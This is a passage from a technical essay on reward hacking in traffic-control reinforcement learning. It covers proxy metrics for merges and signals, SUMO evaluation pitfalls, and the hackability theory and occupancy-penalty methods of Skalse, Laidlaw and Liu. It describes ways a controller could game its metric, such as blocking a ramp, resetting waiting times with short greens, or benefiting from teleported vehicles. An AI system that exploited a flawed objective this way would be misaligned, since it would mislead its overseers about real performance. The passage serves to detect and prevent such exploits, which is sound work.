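| Trained on the original Flow reward | 18.95 | 5.1 |
| Trained on outflow | 16.21 | 6.4 |

The controller trained on average speed drops from first place to last, and the order now matches the order by outflow. (The estimates assume that the road starts empty, that vehicles leave at a constant rate and that each covers 700 metres. They ignore the distance covered by vehicles still on the road at the end.)

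Veksler and colleagues then compare each vehicle with itself. Their metric is the mean relative change from the speed that the same vehicle had under the human baseline:

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\bar v^{(i)} - \bar v^{(i)}_{\text{baseline}}}{\bar v^{(i)}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

$N$ is the number of vehicles using the road during the evaluation. A value of 0.07 means that vehicles were on average 7% faster than in human traffic. The metric compares each vehicle's speed with that same vehicle's speed in human traffic, so it never compares a car from the ramp with a car that drives the whole main road.

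### A reward for every step

This metric would make a poor reward, because a vehicle's average speed is known only at the end of its trip. For training, Veksler and colleagues use the delay that accumulates at each step:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\frac{v_t^{(i)} - v_{\text{free}}}{v_{\text{free}}}\,\Delta t$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of vehicles scheduled to enter by time $t$, $v_{\text{free}}$ is the speed limit at the vehicle's position, and $\Delta t$ is half a second. The constant $C$ only rescales the result. Before rescaling, a vehicle at half the speed limit adds a quarter of a second to the controller's penalty at each step, and one that is standing still or waiting to enter adds the full half-second. In the accompanying derivation, a vehicle is no longer counted once it has left.

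The distance a vehicle covers in one step would take $v_t\,\Delta t/v_{\text{free}}$ seconds at the speed limit. The rest of the step is lost time. Over a completed trip, these losses add up to the total time $T_i$, counted from the scheduled entry, minus the time $T_i^{\text{free}}$ that the trip would take at the speed limit:

$$\sum_t r_t = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_i\left(T_i - T_i^{\text{free}}\right)$$

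The controller cannot change $T_i^{\text{free}}$, so maximising this reward minimises total time, including time spent waiting to enter, provided that every vehicle finishes and later rewards count as much as early ones.

Veksler and colleagues also considered a fixed penalty per step for each vehicle until it leaves. They decided against it because the total penalty shrinks only when a vehicle exits, so the signal comes as late as it does with outflow. The delay reward responds as soon as a vehicle speeds up.

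Flow's built-in delay reward looks similar but, as shown earlier, amounts to average speed. Anyone checking an implementation should confirm that the divisor is constant and the sum includes waiting vehicles.

### Getting entry delays from SUMO

If there is no safe gap for a vehicle at its scheduled time, SUMO puts it in an insertion queue and tries again at later steps. According to SUMO's *TripInfo* documentation, the record for each trip includes the actual entry time (`depart`), the wait before entry (`departDelay`), the arrival time and the route length. A reply in the sumo-user mailing list thread *Regarding vehicle delay in the virtual queues* confirms that the scheduled entry time is `depart` minus `departDelay`.

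The same reply warns that `timeLoss`, SUMO's figure for time lost by driving below the ideal speed, starts counting only when the vehicle actually enters the network. It suggests adding `departDelay`. The sum is close to the delay in the training reward of Veksler and colleagues, so an evaluator can use it to approximate that delay for any controller, however the controller was trained.

By default, the trip file contains only vehicles that arrived. According to the sumo-user mailing list, `--tripinfo-output.write-unfinished` adds vehicles still on the road, and `--tripinfo-output.write-undeparted` adds those that never entered. One user's results, posted on the Eclipse Foundation's site, show 2,000 vehicles loaded and 1,847 inserted. At the end, 185 were still driving and 153 were waiting to enter. The default file would have covered at most 1,662 trips and left out those 338 vehicles, or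 17% of the total.

For comparing two controllers over a fixed period, SUMO's *Statistic Output* gives a formula that covers everyone:

$$\text{total time} = n_{\text{in}}\,(\text{duration} + \text{departDelay}) + n_{\text{waiting}}\times\text{departDelayWaiting}$$

The three times are averages, $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of vehicles that entered, and $n_{\text{waiting}}$ is the number still waiting to enter. The formula requires the options `write-unfinished` and `--duration-log.statistics`. Without `write-unfinished`, the averages include only vehicles that finished their trips.

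Computing a training reward requires the list of waiting vehicles at every step, and SUMO's Python function `getPendingVehicles` returns their IDs. According to SUMO's *Command 0xa4* documentation, requesting the speed of a waiting vehicle returns an error value of $-2^{30}$, or about minus one billion m/s, so the reward code has to substitute zero. Using the list of loaded vehicles for $N_t$ would also be a mistake, because that list includes vehicles scheduled for later. For a simple check during a run, SUMO's *Simulation Value Retrieval* documentation lists `stats.vehicles.waiting`, the number of vehicles currently waiting to enter.

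Some SUMO settings can make the backlog misleading. With `--max-depart-delay`, SUMO discards vehicles that have waited longer than a chosen limit to enter, so the results omit the drivers with the worst delays. SUMO can also "teleport" a vehicle that is stuck in a jam or cannot find a gap in priority traffic, so a car on a blocked ramp might escape in a way no real car could. The statistics file lists the number of teleports by cause, and the evaluator should check that the count is zero or explain why it isn't.

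The simulator can also create a backlog by itself. At its default step of one second, SUMO usually inserts at most one vehicle every two seconds at a given point, or 1,800 an hour. If the demand on a single lane is 2,000 vehicles an hour, about 200 an hour will pile up outside the network even when the road ahead is clear. Veksler and colleagues used half-second steps and an option (`--extrapolate-departpos`) that adjusts a vehicle's starting position to its exact departure time.

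### The results on Interstate 24

Veksler and colleagues tested their controllers on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 24 in Tennessee, where a single-lane ramp joins four main lanes. They ran each configuration with 30 random seeds, and each run lasted 500 seconds with about 1,000 vehicles. The main road received 1,800 vehicles per hour in each lane, the most it could take. After a minute, vehicles also arrived from the ramp for 50 seconds, at 7, 14 or 30 per minute.

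Every 2.5 seconds, the controller receives the average speed and density in 19 road segments, each about 100 metres long. It then sends a following distance or time gap to vehicles with adaptive cruise control in the two segments just before the merge. In the time-gap version, the command ranges from 1.5 seconds, the normal setting, to 6 seconds. Longer gaps thin out the traffic before it reaches the merge.

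The January 2025 version of the study reports gains over human traffic of up to 13% on a single lane and 7% on four lanes when all vehicles are controlled. A later version, which adds control by distance, reports gains of up to 10.6% on four lanes. It also reports gains of up to 6.7% over a fixed lower speed limit and up to 3.4% over a learned controller that sets speed limits. The advantage grew with the share of controlled vehicles.

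These gains are more credible than a similar gain in ordinary average speed, because holding vehicles outside would have counted against the controller. They are weaker evidence about whether the correction prevents manipulation, because a controller that can only lengthen gaps along about 200 metres of road has little power to block the entrance. Veksler and colleagues also do not report results for a controller trained on uncorrected speed on the same road, which would have shown how much difference the correction makes.

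The learned speed-limit controller is a slightly harder test, because it could command any speed down to zero. The best headway controller beat human traffic by 10.6% and the speed-limit controller by at most 3.4%, so the speed-limit controller must have beaten human traffic by roughly 7% in the same conditions. It evidently did not learn to stop traffic there. The missing experiment is to train a controller with the delay reward on the 700-metre merge, where AVs can block the entrance.

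### When the average hides lost time

A percentage change in speed is a poor guide to how many seconds a driver gains or loses. Suppose three vehicles each travel one kilometre.

| | Baseline speed (m/s) | New speed (m/s) | Relative change | Baseline time (s) | New time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | 10 | 20 | +100% | 100 | 50 |
| Vehicle 2 | 4 | 2 | −50% | 250 | 500 |
| Vehicle 3 | 4 | 2 | −50% | 250 | 500 |
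| Together | | | 0% on average | 600 | 1,050 |

In this invented example, the metric does not change even though the three drivers together lose 450 seconds. Doubling a speed of 10 m/s saves 50 seconds per kilometre, while halving a speed of 4 m/s adds 250. Veksler and colleagues report no controller that exploits this flaw in the formula and no test designed to find one, so the exploit has not yet been observed.

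The metric can also rise when total travel time stays the same. If one driver's journey goes from 100 to 200 seconds and another's from 200 to 100, their speeds change by −50% and +100%, an average of +25%. A controller that only changes the order in which vehicles get through would therefore look useful.

Chance has the same effect. If each vehicle's journey time varies by about 20% between runs, independently of the controller, comparing one run with another gives an apparent gain of about 4% on average. With 10% variation, the gain is about 1%. Using the same random seed for both runs should reduce the variation, but small differences in driving can still change which vehicle gets through a merge first. An evaluator can measure the apparent gain due to chance by comparing the human baseline with itself under different seeds, and a claimed gain should be clearly larger than that.

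The delay reward does not share this weakness. Veksler and colleagues show that, when all vehicles finish, it corresponds to the same relative changes, each multiplied by the vehicle's total travel time. In the three-vehicle example, the result is 50 × 1 − 500 × 0.5 − 500 × 0.5, or −450, which is exactly the lost time in seconds. They describe the reward as an approximation to the metric, but it is arguably the better of the two for judging a controller. Their controllers had no incentive to exploit the average during training. The risk arises when someone trains on $J$ directly or uses it to choose among many controllers.

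The average is also lenient towards a controller that shuts out a few vehicles completely, since no vehicle can count for less than −100%. In the I-24 runs with the heaviest merging traffic, about 25 of the 1,000 vehicles came from the ramp. Keeping all 25 out would lower the metric by 2.5 percentage points. If trips normally take about 70 seconds, the others would make up for that by saving less than 2 seconds each. To balance the total time, they would have to save about 9 seconds each, because the 25 would wait nearly seven minutes on average. (The controllers in this experiment act only on the main road, so they could not simply close the ramp.)

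### Vehicles still waiting when the run ends

A vehicle that never enters has covered no distance, so its corrected speed is zero whether it has waited five seconds or five minutes.

The formula fails if the vehicle did not enter under the human baseline either, because it divides by the baseline speed, which is then zero. This would matter on the 700-metre merge, where by the earlier estimate about 132 of 611 vehicles never entered in human traffic. Leaving these vehicles out of the average would bring back the original problem, since a controller could hold them outside without penalty. Total time avoids both problems because each of these vehicles adds its wait so far, whatever happened in the baseline.

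Trips still under way when the run ends cause a smaller error. A car that has just entered and is driving freely towards a jam is recorded at a high speed if the run ends before it reaches the jam. Total time also omits any delay after the run ends, so a controller that leaves a long queue behind can look better than it is.

The usual remedy is to stop adding vehicles at a fixed time and run the simulation until the road is empty. A controller that permanently blocks a ramp would keep the simulation running forever, so the evaluator should set a time limit and report how many vehicles are left when time runs out. Veksler and colleagues chose a run length that lets congestion form and dissolve, which serves the same purpose for a short burst of merging traffic.

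Entry delay is still an approximation, even in a long run. Veksler and colleagues acknowledge that vehicles delayed upstream would not have a speed of zero, but consider counting them that way better than ignoring them. The queue outside the simulated road also takes up no space, so it cannot block exits further upstream. If many vehicles are waiting, simulating a longer road is more informative than correcting the average.

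### When holding vehicles back saves time

A metric that counted every wait as harm would also rule out good controllers. In *Microsimulations of Freeway Traffic Including Control Measures* (2002), Treiber and Helbing simulated ramp metering and found that the time saved on the main road exceeded the time drivers spent waiting on the ramp.

They modelled a section of the German A8 motorway where traffic had broken down on an uphill stretch during the evening rush hour of 2 November 1998. IDM drivers followed one another in a single lane, and 300 vehicles per hour arrived at a ramp. The meter followed a simple rule:

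$$Q_{\text{ramp}}^{\max} = \max\left(0,\; Q_c - Q_{\text{main}}\right)$$

$Q_{\text{main}}$ is the flow on the main road before the ramp, and $Q_c$ is a limit on the combined flow from the main road and the ramp. Vehicles that would exceed the limit wait, and the ramp closes completely when the main-road flow alone reaches $Q_c$.

With the best $Q_c$, the time saved on the main road was greater than the wait on the ramp, except for a short time after five o'clock. Even the drivers from the ramp generally gained, because the road they joined was no longer jammed. When Treiber and Helbing set $Q_c$ 5% lower, the longest wait became comparable to the time saved. As they raised it above the best value, the meter had less and less effect. They describe these results as qualitative and say that a real system would need calibration.

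They judged the meter by the total time from the previous section, counting time spent both waiting on the ramp and on the main road over the whole rush hour. They also required traffic to be flowing freely at the edges of the measured area and at the start and end of the measured period. If congestion extends beyond any of these limits, some of the delay goes unmeasured, and a controller can appear to save time when it has only moved the delay elsewhere.

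Total time distinguishes useful metering on the A8 from the blocked entrance on the 700-metre merge. It rose on the merge but fell on the A8, because the other drivers there saved more time than the waiting drivers lost. Someone who measured only travel time on the main road would keep lowering $Q_c$ until the ramp was closed. They would switch the meter off if they measured only the wait on the ramp.

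## Constraining the controller when the metric stays imperfect

Each replacement for average speed so far has removed one weakness and kept another. There is a mathematical reason to expect this, and it suggests restricting what the controller may do as well as improving the metric.

### Why almost every proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. With $J_1$ and $J_2$ for a policy's expected total under each reward, this means that there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

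$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. A proxy that gives every policy the same score meets this definition, but it is useless for choosing between policies.

A coin toss shows how demanding this is. Suppose one controller is best on both average speed and short commutes, another is worst on both, and every other controller's score is expressed as a percentage of the distance from worst to best. Controller X reaches 60% on speed but 40% on commutes. A controller that tosses a fair coin before each episode to decide whether to act like the best or the worst averages 50% on both. X beats it on speed but loses to it on commutes, so the pair of metrics is hackable. With a suitably weighted coin, the same argument works whenever any controller's two percentages differ.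 The only useful proxy that can't be hacked is therefore one that ranks all controllers exactly as the true reward does.

Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for policies that cannot remember the outcome of a coin toss. It holds for any set of policies that contains all the small variations on at least one of its members. The set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones both meet this condition, so restricting the controller to either set does not avoid the result. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Traffic simulations have continuous speeds and positions, so the theorem covers them only approximately.

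With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is safe, but if it is rewarded only for the attic, it earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, though those two are worth more together. Roughly, a designer can leave things out of the metric if all of them together matter less than any single thing that stays in. A metric that omits the ramp fails this condition if a long wait there can outweigh a small gain on the main road.

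A metric is therefore robust only relative to a set of controllers. An evaluator who has trained 30 controllers without finding an exploit can claim only that those 30 did not exploit the metric, and should report how they were trained. However, the theorem is not a reason to reject a metric, because the misranked pair may differ by a trivial amount or include a controller that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable metric is far from certain to be hacked, and that their definition is arguably too strict. They conclude that, in practice, preventing hacking requires limiting the set of policies or the optimisation.

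### A proxy that works for ordinary driving

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a weaker and more realistic requirement. A designer who picks average speed has ordinary traffic in mind, where faster traffic usually means shorter commutes. They therefore define a proxy relative to a base policy, which for the merge is a neural network that imitates IDM drivers. A reward $\tilde R$ is an $r$-correlated proxy for the true reward $R$ if

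$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R - J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base policy, $J(\pi,R)$ is now the average reward per step under policy $\pi$ (with later steps counting less), and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under $\pi_0$. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed over moments of human-like driving.

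Reward hacking occurs when a controller trained on the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if the best possible controller for it earns a lower true reward than the base policy. A controller therefore passes if its true reward is at least as high as that of human-like traffic, which is a sensible minimum but a low one on a road that is already jammed.

By this definition, average speed on the merge is a proxy because it correlates positively with short commutes under human-like driving. It is also hackable, because the correlation constrains the two rewards only in situations that the base policy often reaches. Human drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp, so those situations have almost no weight in $r$, and the rewards can differ there by any amount.

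### Measuring how far a controller strays

If the trouble lies in situations that human drivers rarely produce, a natural remedy is to charge the controller for producing them. That requires a record of where each policy spends its time. The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in situation $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps again counting less. The average reward is then a weighted sum:

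$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Laidlaw and colleagues compare two occupancy measures with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_0(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}$$

where $\mu_0$ belongs to the base policy. Because of the division by $\mu_0$, extra time in a rare situation costs far more than the same extra time in a common one. Two invented cases show the difference. In each, traffic is either in the situation named or in some other one.

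| Situation | Share of time, human-like driving | Share of time, trained controller | Chi-squared | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV leaves a large gap ahead | 50% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| AV is parked on the ramp | 0.1% | 50% | 249 | 2.8 |

The chi-squared divergence penalizes the parked AV about 6,000 times as much as the larger gap, but the KL divergence, the more common choice, penalizes it only about 140 times as much.

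Comparing the actions that the two policies choose in each situation would be simpler, but small differences in action can add up. Suppose that at each step a human-like car on the ramp has a 0.01% chance of stopping for good, and a trained one has a 1% chance. Their actions differ by less than one percentage point at every step, but after 100 steps about 1% of the human-like cars and 63% of the trained ones are parked. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of penalties on actions alone, there are always problems in which a controller scores better on the penalised proxy and worse on the true reward.

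### The lower bound and the training objective

Their main theorem limits how much harm a controller can do, given how far it strays:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0)}\right)$$

The left side is the improvement in true reward over human-like driving, in standard deviations. The first term in the bracket is the measurable improvement in the proxy. The square root is a deduction for unfamiliar behaviour, and it shrinks as the correlation approaches 1. The theorem applies only if the controller enters only situations that the base policy also enters.

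Suppose the correlation is 0.6, the proxy improves by 0.45 standard deviations, and the divergence is 0.25. The deduction is 0.4, so the true reward improves by at least 0.05/0.6, about 0.08 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.3, the deduction is 0.48 and the bound is negative, so the controller may have made commutes worse. With the parked AV from the table and a correlation of 0.6, average speed would have to rise by more than 12.6 standard deviations for the theorem to guarantee any benefit.

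Dividing by $r$ makes it look as if a weaker proxy gave a larger guarantee. It doesn't, because the proxy can only improve so much for a given divergence. The most that the bound can ever promise is

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

which is about $0.15\sqrt{\chi^2}$ at a correlation of 0.3 and $0.63\sqrt{\chi^2}$ at 0.9. (The paper's text calls the bound decreasing in $r$, but this cap, from its own lemma, rises with $r$.)

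Training then maximises the part of the bound that depends on the controller:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0)}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Nobody can list every traffic situation, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a second neural network, a discriminator. In each round, they run the current controller and the base policy, and train the discriminator to predict which one produced a given moment of driving. They calculate the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_0$ for that moment from the discriminator's output, subtract a multiple of it from the proxy reward, and update the controller with PPO. They also cap the subtracted term, because training crashed with numerical errors when they removed the cap.

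### Results on the merge

The table gives the true reward in thousands, as the median of five training runs with the standard deviation. Closer to zero is better. For each penalty, it shows the coefficient $\lambda$ that worked best.

| Controller | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy (human-like driving) | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed, no penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 |
| Penalty on actions, KL | −1.33 ± 0.05 |
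| Penalty on actions, chi-squared | −1.29 ± 0.10 |
| Penalty on situations only, KL | −1.34 ± 22.6 |
| Penalty on situations only, chi-squared | −2.18 ± 0.38 |
| Penalty on situations and actions, KL | −1.25 ± 0.06 |
| Penalty on situations and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 ± 0.05 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 ± 0.11 |

With the best penalty, a controller trained on a badly flawed proxy achieved about 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward. The simple KL penalty on actions still achieved about 70%, so the theoretical case against action penalties mattered little on this road. It mattered more in two of the other tasks, insulin dosing and pandemic control, where action penalties brought no real improvement over the base policy. A single blocked ramp among the five runs would produce the spread of 22.6 in one row, but it would not show up in the median.

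The researchers picked the best coefficient by looking at the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that this is infeasible when the true reward is unknown during training. The full results for the chi-squared penalty on situations and actions show how much the choice of coefficient matters. The second column is the correlation at which the formula for $\lambda$ would recommend each coefficient.

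| Coefficient (multiples of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$) | Matching correlation | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.9998 | −58.21 ± 5.52 |
| 0.05 | 0.999 | −54.35 ± 2.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | −1.35 ± 30.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | −1.15 ± 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | −1.38 ± 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.85 ± 0.29 |

At half the best coefficient, the spread in results is consistent with the ramp being blocked in two of five runs. Halving the coefficient again, to 0.05, brings the exploit back almost completely. Raising it above the best value lowers the true reward only slowly, and at the largest value tested the reward is still higher than with human-like driving, so an evaluator who has to guess the coefficient should choose a high value.

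The table also provides an answer to part of the objection. Someone who had measured the correlation under human-like driving and used the formula would have chosen a coefficient between 0.2 and 1 for any correlation up to 0.98, and every coefficient tested in that range beat the base policy. Choosing the coefficient this way requires data on the true reward in ordinary traffic, but none from the new controller. However, at the largest and most cautious coefficient, the controller achieved only about a third of the possible improvement.

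### Useful behaviour that no human driver shows

The penalty depends on how unusual a behaviour is, but some unusual behaviour is the reason for using AVs. At the Bay Bridge bottleneck, the trained AVs waited on an open road to keep the inflow below capacity. An IDM driver with nothing ahead does not stop, so this metering would incur much the same penalty as a car parked on a ramp.

Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their bound cannot rise above zero if the only way to improve on the base policy leads through situations the base policy never enters. They also construct problems where a better controller uses only situations the base policy already encounters, but the bound still cannot certify any improvement. In such cases, following the bound does no harm, because the safest choice is to keep driving like the base policy. This helps a road operator avoid a disaster, but traffic does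 not improve, which would disappoint an operator who has paid for AVs.

A different base policy may help. The theorem doesn't require human-like driving, so a designer who wants metering could start from a hand-written rule that already meters. They would then have to measure the correlation again to check that it holds under that rule. The merge results are weak evidence of how well this would work, because there was not much to gain from unfamiliar behaviour on that road. Even the controller trained on the true reward scored −0.93, compared with −1.15 for the best penalised one. A test on the bottleneck would be more informative, but there seems to be none yet.

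### Training against the worst plausible objective

Liu and colleagues keep the same definition of a proxy and go further in their pessimism. The true reward could be any function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, so they train the controller to do as well as possible under the worst of them. With both rewards scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, the worst case has an exact formula, and training maximises

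$$r\,J(\pi,\tilde R) - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0) - J(\pi,\tilde R)^2}$$

The second square root excludes the part of the divergence that directly raises the proxy. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.6, this guarantees an improvement of about 0.10 standard deviations instead of 0.08. With a correlation of 0.3, it still guarantees no improvement.

A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, which for traffic might be commute time, speed, acceleration and the gaps between cars. The worst-case weights show the designer which quantity the controller is most likely to sacrifice. If the list of quantities is wrong, this version loses some of its advantage.

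They trained five controllers per method on the merge and report better worst-case rewards than with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, with competitive true rewards. They also drew 1,000 possible sets of weights at each of several correlations, and the general version had the highest average and the smallest spread over a wide range. The better worst-case results are partly to be expected, since the method trains for the worst case.

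Their most useful finding for an evaluator is that training the discriminator more thoroughly made the controller much less likely to enter situations that human-like driving never produced. In the original method, the discriminator gets only a few updates per round and underestimates how unusual a situation is, so the controller still enters them. These situations are worth checking for in any use of either method, because the theory doesn't cover them. Liu and colleagues leave runs that contain them out of the scores and report the share of such runs separately, so a good score is weak evidence unless that share is close to zero.

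Choosing $r$ remains a problem. The paper tries several values and keeps the one with the best worst-case result, which is 0.3 for traffic. This method avoids using the true reward, but each value of $r$ defines a different set of possible objectives, so the worst cases are not strictly comparable. The paper raises the question of which worst case is meaningful.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use feedback to repair the proxy instead of constraining the controller. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues also applies to a repaired proxy, which therefore needs the same tests as a new metric.

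### Penalties for named behaviours

Most designers of merging controllers use a simpler method, adding a penalty for each thing they do not want. *Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2026) is a detailed recent example. Its AVs can change lanes, accelerate and set gaps on a 320-metre stretch of highway with a 100-metre ramp, and a roadside unit sends them the average speed and density in each zone. The reward is a weighted sum of six terms, for efficiency, safety, comfort, queues, deadlock and lane changes, with the weights chosen by experiment.

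The queue term is

$$r_q = -\log_{10}(Q_p + Q_a)$$

where $Q_p$ is the queue on the main road before the merge and $Q_a$ the queue in the acceleration lane. It discourages AVs from helping one road by jamming the other. But a logarithm grows slowly. Each term also passes through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1, after which a queue of 10 vehicles costs 0.76 and a queue of 20 costs 0.86. Once a queue exists, making it much longer is nearly free. Ibork and colleagues count a vehicle as queuing below 2 m/s, so a line of cars creeping along at 2.1 m/s costs nothing at all.

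The deadlock term applies to a merging AV at position $x$ in an acceleration lane of length $L$:

$$r_d = -\exp\left(-\frac{(x-L)^2}{10L}\right)$$

The penalty is meant to keep AVs from getting stuck at the end of the lane, where it reaches 1. In a 100-metre lane, the penalty is 0.41 for an AV 30 metres from the end, 0.08 at the halfway point, and almost zero at the start. Because it depends on the AV's position and not on whether the AV is moving, an AV can avoid most of the penalty by waiting early in the lane.

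Neither formula includes the ramp before the acceleration lane, which is where an AV could block the cars behind it. The efficiency term gives some protection there, because half of it compares each AV's speed with the speed limit, so a parked AV receives the maximum penalty at every step. That half does not count the human drivers stuck behind the AV, and none of the six terms counts vehicles that cannot enter the road.

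That last gap matters in this experiment because a large backlog outside the network is unavoidable. Demand on the main road was 3,600 vehicles per hour in each lane, and Cui and colleagues give the capacity of a real lane as 2,250. Ibork and colleagues measure efficiency by average speed, which reached 23.3 m/s with 60% AVs, against 22.4 m/s for the best of three other methods. They also report that 93% of vehicles from the ramp merged without stopping or crashing, compared with 83% for that method. The merge rate is good evidence that the AVs were not shutting the ramp. But it covers only vehicles that entered, and without inflow and outflow we can't tell how many drivers the road served.

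Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints in general move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights. The formulas in *Z-Merge* support this, since each term has its own thresholds and misses some cases. One advantage of penalties over staying close to human driving is that they let an AV try anything the designer did not think to forbid, including metering, but the same freedom lets it find exploits the designer did not foresee.

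Ibork and colleagues did not train a controller with the queue or deadlock term removed, so their results cannot show whether either term prevented anything. Anyone who already has the simulation can test this with little extra work by removing one term at a time, retraining from scratch with several seeds, and counting how many of the vehicles scheduled on each road reach the exit. If removing the deadlock term changes nothing, the AVs probably would not have gotten stuck anyway, and the result should not be attributed to that term.

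## Testing the metrics used for traffic signals

A learned traffic signal can shut a road more easily than an AV can, because showing a red light is one of its normal actions. At each decision, the controller either extends the current green or requests another phase, which is a set of movements that can safely have a green light at the same time. The simulator adds the yellow light and enforces a minimum green time. Some well-known experiments set no maximum, so a controller that gains from keeping a side road at red can do so for the whole episode.

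### What the usual rewards count

SUMO-RL is an open-source library for training signal controllers in SUMO. Its documentation page *Traffic Signal* defines four of the five usual rewards. The fifth, throughput, is common in published studies.

| Reward | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | Vehicles below 0.1 m/s on the incoming lanes | Creeping vehicles, and queues that reach back beyond those lanes |
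| Waiting time | Standing time of the vehicles on the incoming lanes | Time lost by driving slowly |
| Pressure | Vehicles leaving the junction minus vehicles approaching it | How long anyone has been there |
| Average speed | Speed of the vehicles at the junction, as a fraction of the maximum | How many vehicles there are |
| Throughput | Vehicles that cleared the junction since the last decision | Everyone still waiting |

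Other software uses the same names for different quantities. *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, by Koohy, Stein and colleagues, defines a "queue" reward that counts every vehicle on the incoming lanes, moving or not. *Metrics*, from LibSignal, a library for comparing signal controllers, lists an "approximated delay". Like Flow's delay reward, it amounts to average speed if all lanes have the same speed limit.

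According to SUMO-RL's *Reward* page, the default reward is the change in waiting time since the previous step. OpenEnv, a collection of training environments, has the same default and offers average speed, queue length and pressure as alternatives.

The weaknesses in the next two subsections follow from how the metrics are defined. The comparisons described later don't report any controller exploiting them, but those studies weren't designed to check for this.

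### Waiting time that disappears

SUMO offers two measures of waiting time. `getWaitingTime` returns how long a vehicle has been stopped, and resets to zero once the vehicle moves faster than 0.1 m/s. `getAccumulatedWaitingTime` adds up waiting time across stops, but by default only within the last 100 seconds.

Suppose twelve cars have each waited a minute at a red light, for a total of 720 seconds. A very short green lets two of them through. The other ten roll forward a few metres and stop again, which resets their waiting times, so the total drops to almost zero although ten cars are still in the queue. A controller trained on this measure could therefore score well by giving a side road many short greens that let few cars through. The total waiting time in SUMO's trip records would reveal this, because it includes the minute each of the ten cars had already waited.

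The second kind of waiting time stops growing once a car has stood for 100 seconds. Five cars that have each stood that long have a total of 500 seconds, and the total is still 500 after four minutes. If the reward is the change in this total, holding the cars longer doesn't reduce it. Releasing them adds 500 to the reward whenever it happens, so only discounting favors releasing them sooner. The option `--waiting-time-memory` can lengthen the 100-second window, so an evaluator should check which value the training code passes to SUMO. The longest individual wait shows whether any car reached the limit.

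A reward based on changes has another peculiarity. If $W_t$ is the total waiting time of the approaching vehicles at step $t$, the changes over an episode add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(W_t - W_{t+1}\right) = W_0 - W_T$$

Everything between the first and last step cancels. Two controllers that start with an empty junction and end with 200 seconds of waiting both score −200, even if one of them had ten times as much waiting in between. As a metric, the episode total is therefore useless. As a training reward it works better, because discounting by a factor $\gamma$ per step changes the sum to

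$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(W_t - W_{t+1}\right) = W_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}W_t$$

Maximising this is the same as minimising the discounted waiting time itself, so an evaluator should judge such a controller by the average of $W_t$, or better by travel time, and never by its total reward.

The teleporting mentioned earlier can also remove waiting vehicles from the road. When the first vehicle at a junction has stood for 300 seconds, SUMO by default treats this as gridlock and moves the vehicle to the next free stretch of its route. If there is no room, the vehicle stays in an invisible buffer and moves along its route virtually. Teleporting can happen at a red light. In the sumo-user thread *Time-to-teleport*, a user asks how to prevent it for a vehicle waiting at a signal.

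A side road that never gets a green light would therefore still lose about twelve vehicles per lane per hour. Each removal shortens the queue by one and erases five minutes of waiting. If only twelve vehicles an hour use the road, the signal would appear to be serving it slowly.

Another thread, *Are the data contains "Teleporting Vehicle" Trust-able?*, gives a rule of thumb from a simulation of Berlin that teleporting is not a worry if it affects fewer than one vehicle in 250. That is too lenient for this purpose. If the main road carries 3,000 vehicles an hour and twelve are removed from a closed side road, the rate is one in 251, just under the threshold. A better test, also suggested in the thread, is to check whether a different time limit changes the results. Setting `--time-to-teleport` to a negative value turns off removal for waiting, so stranded vehicles stay in the queue, where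 the evaluator can see them.

### Empty junctions and long queues

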